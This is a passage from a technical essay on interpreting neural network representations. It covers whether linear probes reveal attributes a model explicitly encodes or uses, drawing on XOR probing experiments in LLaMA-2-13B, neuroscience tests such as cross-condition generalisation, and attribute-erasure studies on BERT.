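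Such a term arises whenever a network writes attribute a slightly differently when b is present. If a has the vector v when b is 0 and v + δ when b is 1, the activations contain the product term abδ. Attention could cause this in a language model. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among positions, so a head that helps carry both attributes may contribute less to each when both are present.

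ReLU units also produce interactions without being designed to. A wide layer with random positive and negative weights will contain many units that behave roughly like ReLU(a − b) or ReLU(b − a), and the sum of these two is the XOR of a and b.

### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested whether a real language model makes XORs readable when it has no use for them. He was responding to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had suggested that when two attributes are linearly readable in a language model, their XOR often is too, though Shah did not claim this for arbitrary attributes. Marks found even this limited claim hard to believe and set out to disprove it.

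Marks used true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, about 3,000 in all. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", as in "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." Each statement had three yes-or-no attributes: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B and stored the activations at layer 14 for the final full stop. He then trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the statements to predict each attribute and each XOR of attributes, and tested them on the rest.

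The probes read "has Alice XOR has not" with almost perfect accuracy, well above the 75 per cent that an "or" probe would get. There is no obvious reason for a model to compute whether a statement has exactly one of the prefix "Alice" and the word "not". Marks got similar results with the names at the end of the statement, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

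The probes were trained on about 2,400 statements in 5,120 dimensions, so by Cover's theorem they could have fitted almost any labels on those statements. That cannot explain their accuracy on held-out statements. Memorising cities would not help either, because a statement and its negation had the same prefix and therefore opposite XOR labels, so a probe that labelled statements by city would get one of each pair wrong.

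Some probes in a control experiment scored below 50 per cent, which revealed a flaw in the split between training and test data. Marks traced the low scores to the balance of the full dataset. If the dataset contains five true and five false statements about India, for example, a training set with more of the true ones leaves more of the false ones for the test set. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth then does worse than chance. This flaw lowers scores, so it does not explain the success on XOR.

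Marks also subtracted the average activation vector of the negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without "not". Afterwards, a linear probe could no longer detect the word "not", but it could still read "has Alice XOR has not". This is what we would expect if the activations contained a product term. Subtracting the averages removes the part of the vector that depends on b alone but leaves the part in which the effect of a depends on b. It also removes the "or" shortcut, because a alone carries no information about the XOR.

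To find out whether training mattered, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter tables. This destroys what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of its weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled network, since each word always enters it as the same vector. Probes for the XOR of the two did not exceed 75 per cent accuracy.

Others did not always find the effect. One researcher added the two names to 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed a different model for "is Alice XOR is positive". The probes scored over 90 per cent on each attribute but at most 75 per cent on the XOR, no better than an "or" probe. A shortage of training data is unlikely to be the cause with so many examples. Imperfect readings of the sentiment may partly explain the low XOR score, and the researcher expressed low confidence in the result. In another attempt, on the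 much smaller Pythia-70M, probes beat 75 per cent only at the last layer and one stage of training. The evidence therefore supports the claim that XORs are readable in LLaMA-2-13B for the pairs that Marks tried, but not that they are readable in general.

### Why would a model contain an XOR it does not need?

Shah's original reason was that XORs are useful. If a, b and their XOR each have their own direction, a single weighted sum can separate the values of any of the 16 yes-or-no functions of a and b, so later layers could use any of these functions. XORs with "not" have an obvious use, because the truth of a negated statement is the XOR of the underlying claim's truth and the presence of "not". A model might combine "not" with many attributes and use only some of the results. This explanation is less convincing for "true" and "banana" after random text, which Marks considered the clearer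 case of a useless XOR.

A related proposal is that early layers process the text before the model has worked out what the task requires, so computing many combinations and discarding most of them later could be worthwhile. If so, useless XORs should be rarer in models trained to have few active units, or in small models trained to imitate large ones.

The other family of explanations treats the XORs as incidental. Marks first considered that a large network might produce them by chance, but took the shuffled weights as evidence against this. Marks instead favoured, without much confidence, an explanation based on the useful attributes that a trained model computes. Some of these may happen to correlate with "a and b" beyond their correlations with a and b separately. A probe could add these signals up, just as the majority vote combined eleven weak proxies. The near-perfect accuracy troubled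 Marks, because reaching it would take many such attributes, or a few with very little noise.

Another question is how far this extends to XORs of more than two attributes. Twenty attributes have 190 pairwise XORs, but more than a million XORs if larger groups are included. Shah expected the effect to fade as more attributes are combined, because accidental interactions get weaker and large combinations are less useful. Marks replied that a model that combines every pair, regardless of whether the result is useful, would need some record of which attributes are basic, or it would go on to combine XORs with other XORs. Shah answered that no record is necessary if the model represents the XORs more weakly, or with more interference, than the basic attributes.

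### XORs from random layers

Later that year, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) gave the incidental explanation a mathematical basis in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They proved that when the inputs are yes-or-no attributes and only a few are active at once, a sufficiently wide layer of ReLU units with random weights almost certainly makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, with a small error.

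To read "a and b", the probe gives a positive weight to every unit in which the weights for a and b have the same sign, and an equal negative weight to every other unit. Four units show why this works:

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) = |a + b| − |a − b|

The result is 2 when both attributes are present and 0 otherwise, so halving it gives the AND. In a random layer, the other active attributes add noise to each unit, and averaging over many units reduces that noise. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an earlier write-up of the work, responds to Marks directly. Once a layer makes every AND readable, every XOR is readable too, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, and the layer can do this for far more pairs than it has units.

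Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's finding, and conclude that a probe's success may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept. But the theorem is hard to reconcile with the shuffled network, which also had random weights yet showed no readable XOR. This may be because the conditions differ. The theorem describes a single wide layer with clean, sparse inputs. In the shuffled LLaMA, information about "Alice" had to pass through many layers of scrambled attention to reach the full stop, where there was also other information about the sentence. An interaction could have been present but too weak for a probe with 2,400 examples to detect.

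A small experiment in the discussion of Marks's results gives similar evidence. After vectors of random +1s and −1s passed through ten random layers, the XOR of two coordinates was readable only if each coordinate was repeated many times in the input. All the coordinates are active at once, so the others can drown out the interaction between any two. Repeating those two increases their influence.

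The theory also gives no guarantee at the size of real models. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the layer that Hänni and colleagues specially construct needs a width that grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of attributes. For 1,000 attributes, that factor alone is about five million (with natural logarithms). The survey also stresses that the attributes must be readable with a small error. If a boundary separates their values but leaves no gap between them, in some cases no layer can make their AND linearly readable.

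In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. The networks usually had 1,000 ReLU units for the 4,950 pairs. Every unit depended on every input, with one of two possible weights, and contributed to the reading of every pair, whereas each unit in the construction by Hänni and colleagues depends on only a small random subset of the inputs. Other weighted sums of the same units gave the XORs. A similar pattern appeared when Newgas fixed the units' input weights at random values and trained only the readout, so training the input weights had mostly improved the accuracy of a computation that random weights already provided.

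However, these networks were trained to compute ANDs, whereas LLaMA was trained to predict text. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that trained networks may not use the mechanisms in the theoretical constructions. It adds that average error can mislead when a layer computes a very large number of combinations, because the layer may get fewer than one in 10²¹ of them wrong on average and still make at least one error on most inputs. The theory and the toy models make accidental XORs plausible, but they do not establish where the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B came from.

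### When an unrelated attribute changes

Readable XORs can also cause errors in probes for other attributes. Suppose we train a probe for a on data in which b is always false, such as a truth probe on statements that never contain "not". On this data, "a XOR b" always equals a. When b is true in later inputs, the XOR is the opposite of a, so any weight the probe has placed on it pushes the probe's output toward the wrong answer.

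How much this matters depends on the relative strength of the two signals. Let A be +1 if a is true and −1 if it is false, and let X be +1 or −1 for the XOR in the same way. The network writes A into one coordinate and rX into another, so r is the strength of the XOR relative to a. If both coordinates have equal random noise, the best probe on the training data weights them in the ratio 1 to r. Apart from the noise, its score is

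A + r²X

During training X equals A, and the score is (1 + r²)A. Once b is true, X equals −A, and the score falls to (1 − r²)A. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate, the probe has these accuracies, in per cent:

| Strength of the XOR, r | New inputs with b false | New inputs with b true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 0.25 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.4 | 75.8 |
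| 1 | 99.8 | 50.0 |

A more strongly represented XOR makes the probe more accurate on inputs that resemble the training data, because it gives the probe a second signal for *a*. An ordinary held-out test would therefore give higher scores to the probes that transfer worst.

Marks first considered the bottom row, where all the directions are equally strong. If every XOR were that strong, a probe would fail completely whenever any unrelated attribute changed, but in practice probes often transfer fairly well. In Marks's own data, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked on the "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to negated ones.

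Differences in strength, which Marks and Shah call salience, can explain both results. A direction is more salient if the activations vary more along it. Marks ranked the directions in LLaMA's activations by salience. The word "not" appeared along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Shah pointed out that if a is twice as salient as the XOR, a can still outweigh the XOR after b changes, which matches the row for r = 0.5.

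The poor transfer to negated statements is also consistent with this explanation. The XOR of a statement's truth with the presence of "not" equals the truth of the claim with "not" removed. That is useful for a model to compute, so it may be as salient as the truth of the whole statement. The XOR of truth with the presence of "Alice" has no such use and is probably much less salient. Marks did not measure the salience of these two XORs, so this part of the explanation remains a conjecture.

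Newgas offers a reason why a probe would pick up a basic attribute rather than an XOR. In a worked example with four groups of units, the largest weight needed to read a single input is 4, but reading the XOR takes one of about 13. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which pushes the probe towards the basic attribute. Newgas notes that this preference may reverse for some settings if the penalty is on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

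Marks and Shah disagreed about whether this is a new kind of failure. Shah compared it to a simulated agent that learns to collect shields while monsters are always around, and keeps collecting them once the monsters are gone. Marks thought the agent had learned from an ordinary correlation between shields and high scores, whereas an XOR can mislead a probe even if no basic attribute is correlated with *a* in the training data. Shah replied that the XOR itself is correlated with *a* in that data, so this is still a case of spurious correlation.

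Varying b removes the problem. If b is true in half of the training examples, independently of a, the XOR no longer helps to predict a, and the best linear probe gives it no weight. But the researcher would have to vary every attribute whose XOR with a is salient in this way, including any that nobody has thought to label.

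## What does explicit encoding add to linear readability?

A linear probe could read from LLaMA-2-13B's activations whether a text contains exactly one of the words "Alice" and "not", but there is no sign that the model reserves any part of its activations for that attribute. Many researchers would therefore hesitate to say that the model encodes it explicitly. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long disagreed about what "explicitly" requires.

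### Visible, or quick to use?

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that our intuitions about explicitness come from written language and conflict with one another. In the summary Steiner (2005) gives in *Mental Explicitness*, a printed word has a definite place on the page, keeps its meaning when it moves to another sentence, has a definite meaning, and is immediately clear to anyone who knows the language. Representations in a mind need not have all four properties. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" both determine the number five, but most readers must calculate to get it from the phrase, though a reader who has memorised the powers of five can recall it.

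Kirsh gave priority to speed: "Explicitness really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". The proposed criterion is constant-time access, meaning that reading the information takes no longer as the structure containing it grows. Looking up an entry at a known address takes constant time, but searching an unsorted list takes longer as the list grows. By this standard a linearly readable attribute is explicit, because one weighted sum is enough for every input. The later symbols in an onion code are not explicit, because reading each one requires first peeling off the earlier ones.

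Robert Hadley replied that Kirsh had not shown our use of the word "explicit" to be confused. He also thought the constant-time requirement was far too strict, since almost no sentence of natural language would count as explicit, presumably because longer sentences take longer to understand. His own definitions preserve our usual judgements about clear cases.

Steiner objects that definitions based on access describe what a system can do with information but leave out the structure that carries it. Under such definitions, knowledge stored in a network's connections can also qualify as explicit while the system is not using it. Steiner instead calls a content explicit when a distinct physical structure occurs whose function is to carry that content. Two such structures may share some of their neurons, or all of them if something else distinguishes the two. *Explicitness with psychological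 ground* takes an intermediate position, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

### Information that nothing stands for

A system can also have information without any structure that stands for it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes a program that diagnoses faults in circuits and reaches the instruction "check the capacitors" only after verifying that the power supply works. While the program executes that instruction, it has this information, although its memory may contain no record of it. A probe given only the current instruction's number could still predict "the power supply works" without error.

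Other information depends on the surroundings. The directions "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" lead to Cummins's house, but nobody could work out its location from them without a map or the streets. A probe applied to the directions alone could not recover the location either.

Cummins also distinguishes executing a rule from representing it. A chess program may contain the instruction to bring out the queen early, but Cummins denies that the program believes this rule, because it cannot use the rule as a premise or test it against evidence. In a neural network, such a rule would be in the weights. These stay the same for every input, so a probe trained on activations has no variation from which to learn the rule.

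### What neuroscientists mean by "explicit"

Neuroscientists often use "explicit" in a sense close to Kirsh's. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that researchers sometimes call information explicit if downstream neurons can read it directly. They treat success with a linear decoder as evidence of this, because a single neuron can compute a weighted sum.

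Some neuroscientists require more than linear readability. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* looks for brain areas that represent structure "explicitly and separately from the stimuli themselves". This is the stricter sense of explicit encoding, which requires a fixed part of the code for the attribute.

A probe's weights do not reveal such a part. Suppose one measurement contains the attribute plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, it then gives a large weight to a measurement that carries no information about the attribute on its own.

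How far a probe generalises is more informative. Even the retina responds differently to a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, so a decoder trained on its responses to those two photographs will also work on new recordings of responses to the same photographs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend testing the decoder on different cats and dogs to find out whether a brain area distinguishes the two categories.

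### Training under some conditions and testing under others

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used cross-condition generalisation to define when a brain represents a variable abstractly. Researchers usually test a decoder on trials held back from every experimental condition. To test cross-condition generalisation, they train the decoder on some conditions and test it on others, as *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains.

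Four points show the difference. Suppose a network writes attribute a into x, attribute b into y, and half of their product into z.

| Point (x, y, z) | a | b | Exactly one of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, ½) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Linear probes can read all three attributes perfectly, including the XOR, because the product term z makes the score x + y − 4z − ½ positive exactly when the XOR is true.

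If we now train the probes only on the two points where b is 0, both learn the score x − ½, because those points differ only in x, and a and the XOR have the same labels there. On the two points where b is 1, the probe for a classifies both correctly and the probe for the XOR gets both wrong, so cross-condition generalisation is 100 per cent for a and 0 for the XOR, even though ordinary decoding is 100 per cent for each. Training where b is 1 and testing where b is 0 gives the same result if the boundary lies midway between the two training points.

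A score of 0 is worse than guessing, because the probe's answers are systematically reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* found a similar reversal in human brain activity. It trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether people's own position was on the left or the right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey they had chosen. For the prey they had not chosen, it scored 0.32, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the code for left and right was reversed.

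Treating this as a test for a "fixed part" of the code is difficult because the sum x + y − 4z is also fixed, and it gives the XOR at all four points. If any weighted sum counts as a part, then the XOR is explicitly encoded, and explicit encoding means no more than linear readability under all the conditions. The cross-condition test also requires that the change an attribute makes to the activations under one condition resemble the change it makes under the others.

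The parallelism score measures this resemblance as the cosine of the angle between the two changes. Switching a on moves the point by (1, 0, 0) when b is 0 and by (1, 0, ½) when b is 1, so the cosine is 0.89. For the XOR, the changes are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, −½), so the cosine is −0.89.

The two measures can disagree. If changing b from 0 to 1 moves every point two units along the direction that represents a, the changes due to a remain exactly parallel. But a probe trained where b is 0 will have its threshold in the wrong place, and will classify every point as positive when b is 1.

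The result also depends on which attribute is stronger. If the XOR had its own direction and were stronger than a, the XOR would pass the test and a would fail. So an attribute may fail only because another signal was stronger in the training conditions.

### Results from monkeys and language models

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a task with several variables. They found that the neurons represented multiple variables in a form that generalised across conditions, but that a linear classifier could also read many other variables from the same activity. Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and most of these divisions don't correspond to any meaningful variable. If a linear probe can read many of them, its success with a meaningful one is not very surprising. Generalisation across conditions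 helps to pick out the variables that have a special place in the code.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied the same measures to Llama and Qwen models. The models saw made-up words such as "baf", chose "left" or "right" for each, and received a reward for correct choices. Sometimes all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake can immediately change its answers for the other words, whereas a model that learns each word separately makes a mistake on each one.

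Averaged over all layers, a linear probe decoded which set of answers was in force with 0.750 accuracy, but its cross-condition score was only 0.591. After further training on sequences from the task, these figures rose to 0.869 and 0.666, and the share of sessions in which the models inferred the reversal rose from 16 to 76 per cent.

This fits the idea that a consistent code supports inference, but ordinary readability improved even more. Zeng and Wang therefore trained models only to make the changes due to each variable parallel, not to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43 per cent. This is better evidence for the role of geometry, though such training changes the weights and could have affected the models in other ways.

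### Predicting the representation from the attributes

An ordinary probe's score does not show how much of a representation an attribute accounts for. The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* predicts the activations from a list of attributes, using linear regression, and measures the share of their variance that remains unexplained. The researchers then leave out one attribute and fit the probe again:

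contribution = unexplained share without the attribute − unexplained share with all attributes

In the four-point example, if the points are equally common, a and b each contribute 17/35 of the variance, or about 49 per cent. The XOR contributes the remaining 1/35, or about 3 per cent. Without noise, ordinary linear probes would read all three perfectly.

The study applied both kinds of probe to wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. At the best layer for each attribute, ordinary probes identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5 per cent and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. Although the speaker was easier to predict, the encoding probe found that speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did at every layer. In a version trained further to identify speakers, the top layers reflected almost only the speaker's identity, and speech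 sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations. Ordinary probes could still predict speech sounds from those layers to some extent.

Encoding probes also help separate correlated attributes, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. In BERT and in the speech models, leaving grammatical attributes out of the probe's inputs increased the unexplained variance even when those inputs included a description of each word. The activations therefore contained something related to grammar that the word descriptions could not account for.

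The size of a contribution depends partly on how the researcher describes the attribute. When the researchers compressed each word's description from 100 numbers to 25, the contribution fell to about 57 per cent of its original value. Comparing one attribute across several models is therefore safer than comparing different attributes in one model. An attribute can also be explicitly encoded and still make a small contribution, because the activations may vary very little along its own direction.

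### Computing a posterior or copying the input?

A network may also appear to encode an attribute when it has only passed its inputs forward. This matters in the debate about whether brains and networks represent probabilities. Suppose we estimate an object's position from two cues of varying reliability. The posterior is the probability of each possible position given both cues, and it is wide when the cues are unreliable.

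Orhan and Ma argued in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016) that networks trained only to make good estimates also encode the width of the posterior. They froze the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues and connected it to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which would be impossible if the hidden layer had discarded the reliability of the first two.

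Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that a "copycat" layer, which only copies the two cues, would pass this test too. The cues determine the posterior, so the rest of the network can work out everything it needs from the copies. They call the mistake the readout fallacy.

They therefore trained two non-linear probes on each network, one to recover the posterior and one to reconstruct the inputs. By their definition, a strong probabilistic representation lets a probe recover the posterior but not the inputs, because computing a posterior means discarding everything irrelevant to it. Networks that combined two cues, or estimated the sum of two quantities, did not meet this standard. The probes recovered the posterior reasonably well, but also reconstructed the inputs about as well as they did from a copycat.

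Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. These networks discarded some of their input, especially older measurements, though less than the optimal method would. The posterior was harder to recover from them than from a copycat, and it became even harder to recover during training. The networks still tracked the quantity accurately.

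The strong standard requires more than explicit encoding. A vector that held the posterior in one part and a copy of the inputs in another would fail it only because of the copy. If a language model's activations identify the whole prompt, then in exact arithmetic they would fail it for almost any attribute. Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weak version, which allows the inputs to remain as long as a linear probe can read the posterior.

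On the task with two cues, the networks met this weaker standard, but so did the copycat. When the networks estimated a sum, the posterior was easier to read linearly from them than from the copycat, but the gap between linear and non-linear probes was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks. On the tracking task, there was little sign of a linear code. The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, for which the exact posterior is known, so the results may not hold for larger models. But they show that recovering a posterior from a layer is weak evidence that the layer has computed it.

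### Which attributes form the basic vocabulary?

In the tests so far, the researcher chooses the list of attributes. In the example with four points, we took a and b as basic and the XOR as derived, but any two of the three determine the third. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a way to choose which attributes are basic. They assume a linear representation in which at most K attributes are active in any text. They also require that the attributes' vectors differ enough that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. This excludes the onion code, in which some vectors are parallel.

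Under these assumptions, and if texts combine features in enough different ways, they prove that the list is unique in that no other list can describe every text exactly with fewer than K features at a time. Any shorter list must use at least 2K features for some text. They call the features on the unique list atomic.

They illustrate the reason with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for "tree beside pavement" would shorten the usual description. But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are therefore more economical overall.

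The theorem does not show that real models satisfy its assumptions. Sparse autoencoders learn such lists from activations, but they often find different features when their size changes, which seems to count against a unique list. But Peng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable limit on active features, a small autoencoder should find the most common atoms and a larger one should add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features.

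About 70 per cent of the features found at an autoencoder size of roughly 4,000 had matches at all five larger sizes. Any two autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance. The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits into narrower ones in a larger autoencoder should return in a still larger one. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes.

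These results make it less likely that the choice of features is arbitrary, though about 30 per cent of the features in the first test had no match at one or more of the larger sizes. All the autoencoders are also designed to find the same kind of description, a sum of a few features, so some of the agreement may come from the method. The theory gives a reason to prefer one vocabulary over another, but an attribute outside the preferred vocabulary, such as an accidental XOR, could still be linearly readable.

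### A dedicated code that is not linear

Explicit encoding does not guarantee linear readability either. Suppose a network reserves one coordinate for an attribute, writing 0 when the attribute is present and 1 or −1 at random when it is absent. The coordinate keeps this meaning whatever the other attributes are, but no single threshold separates 0 from both 1 and −1. If the attribute is present half the time, the best linear probe on this coordinate is 75 per cent accurate.

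A unit that responds only to values near 0 would read the attribute perfectly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas include such a unit, known as a radial basis function, among the simple operations a single neuron could perform. A probe of this kind, trained under one condition, would also work under all the others. The example is artificial, but it shows that having a dedicated place in the code and being linearly readable are separate properties. The XOR in the table is linearly readable but has no dedicated place in the code, if we judge by the cross-condition test.

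### Explicit for which reader?

The radial unit can read what a linear unit cannot, so one could object that information is explicit only for a particular reader. Kirsh accepts this and measures the explicitness of information by the computation a given creature must perform to extract it. On that view, encrypted text is explicit for a machine with the key built in. If we can choose any reader, then all the information present in a representation is explicit, and "explicit" means no more than "present".

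In a parallel debate about probabilities, *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) describes what it calls pan-probabilism, the view that every representation is probabilistic because any representation can serve as evidence in a probabilistic calculation. The paper rejects this view as useless for distinguishing one neural population from another, and looks instead at the role a representation plays in computation.

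The objection is right that every test discussed here depends on a reader or a format. Cross-condition generalisation is usually tested with a linear reader, and encoding probes use linear regression on a chosen list of attributes. Kalburge and Lengyel acknowledge that if only a very large probe could reconstruct the inputs, a simpler circuit might behave as if those inputs were gone. The atomic theory depends least on a reader, but it assumes that the right description is a sum of a small number of features.

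Whether an attribute is explicitly encoded depends on the reader and the conditions we choose, but the answer is not arbitrary. Once we specify both, the representation determines whether the reader can recover the attribute under all of those conditions. A neural network also has a natural choice of reader, because its architecture determines which operations the next layer can perform. A claim that an attribute is explicitly encoded should therefore state both the reader and the range of conditions. Explicit encoding goes beyond ordinary linear readability by requiring that the reader can recover the attribute across that range.

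## Does the model use what a probe can extract?

A probe can extract an attribute that the model doesn't use. Su and Zhang prove this with a representation that holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and a model whose output is the sign of Z. M is explicitly encoded, since it has its own coordinate and a probe can read it without error. But changing M never changes the output, so the model doesn't use it.

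We know the rule that produces the output in that example, but not in a trained network. Researchers have therefore either trained a model on a task for which the attribute is useless and checked whether probes still find it, or removed the attribute from a trained model and measured how much its performance drops.

### Training a model that has no use for tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) took the first approach in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected some 70,000 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. A model trained only on these pairs gains nothing by distinguishing past from present. They built similar datasets with only singular subjects and only singular objects, and trained comparison models on equally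 large random samples of the full collection. They then probed all the models on new sentences in which the tense or number varied.

These are the probes' accuracies, in per cent, for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varied in training | Pretrained word vectors: property fixed | Random word vectors: property varied | Random word vectors: property fixed |
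|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant during training changed the accuracy by less than one point in every row. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising which words are past tense, because the relevant words in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training data.

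Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, the probes did much worse but still beat guessing, and it still made no difference whether the property had varied.

In a second, artificial task, a network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet probes detected it well above chance. When the researchers shrank the network, it performed the task as well as before, but the probes' accuracy fell.

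### Why does unused information stay?

Training rewards a network for correct outputs, but not directly for discarding information. A network with spare capacity can keep irrelevant information without making its outputs worse, which fits the result with smaller networks. In a model whose layers add corrections to a running sum, information written by an early layer remains until a later layer cancels it. In decoder-only transformers, the injectivity theorem implies that training almost never deletes information completely, though training can make the information harder to extract.

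A representation can also contain an attribute the task doesn't need because it comes with information the task does need. To compare two sentences, for example, a model needs information about which words they contain, and "walked" differs from "walk" in tense as well as in spelling. The same vector may also be used for several tasks, so an attribute that one task doesn't use may be there for another. Ravichander and colleagues accept that probes give information about what a later task could use, and Lovering and colleagues found that after further training, models tend to rely on features that are easy to extract.

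Finally, the attribute a probe extracts may be left over from earlier computation. An earlier layer may have used it, or copied what was needed to another position, without erasing the original.

### Removing an attribute by projection

To test a finished model, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased an attribute from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection. It starts by training an ordinary linear probe with weights θ. It then subtracts from each activation vector r the part that lies along θ:

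r′ = r − [(θ · r) / (θ · θ)] θ

For example, let θ = (1, 1) and r = (2, 3). The dot product θ · r is 5 and θ · θ is 2, so we subtract 2.5 × (1, 1) and get r′ = (−0.5, 0.5). The weighted sum for this vector is zero, as it now is for every other vector, and the probe can no longer tell them apart. (The nullspace is the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero.)

A new probe may still be able to predict the attribute from a different direction. The method therefore trains a second probe on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe beats always guessing the most common label by no more than one percentage point. For an attribute with several values, each round removes one direction per value.

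Removing directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors might harm the model whatever those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly in this version of the test, in which it could see the word it had to predict.

| Attribute | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after erasure |
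|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Erasing parts of speech damaged word prediction far more than random removal did. Probes could also easily extract the beginnings and ends of phrases, with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy against about 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label, but erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Across the six attributes, probe accuracy and the damage from erasure were almost uncorrelated (p = 0.871). Six attributes are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries are still a counterexample to the idea that a model uses whatever a probe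 can extract.

The evidence about grammatical relations is weak, because removing 738 random directions had nearly the same effect as erasing the relations. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, removing random directions and erasing the relations left it with the same accuracy, 4.7 per cent.

For parts of speech, BERT's errors suggest that the method removed roughly what it was meant to. With the words hidden, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy in predicting determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 per cent, but its accuracy on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT also replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final".

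The finding about phrase boundaries applies to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT used the boundaries in earlier layers. When they erased information about the boundaries from middle layers, with the words hidden, BERT's predictions got worse, though only slightly for phrase beginnings.

### How BERT uses grammatical number

Word prediction depends on many attributes, so a fall in accuracy is hard to trace to any one of them. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that cannot be solved without the attribute they erased, grammatical number. BERT received sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies" and had to give "goes" a higher probability than "go". The correct verb depends on the number of "boy", and the plural "keys" is a distractor.

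Lasri and colleagues applied the same projection method to one layer at a time, at either the subject noun or the hidden verb. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell as a result. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before any processing.

| Erased at | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
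| Verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

BERT clearly uses this information. Above layer 0, removing as many random directions lowered performance by at most one point. Erasing the verb's number directions from the noun's representation, or the noun's from the verb's, also did little harm, which shows that BERT encodes grammatical number differently in nouns and verbs.

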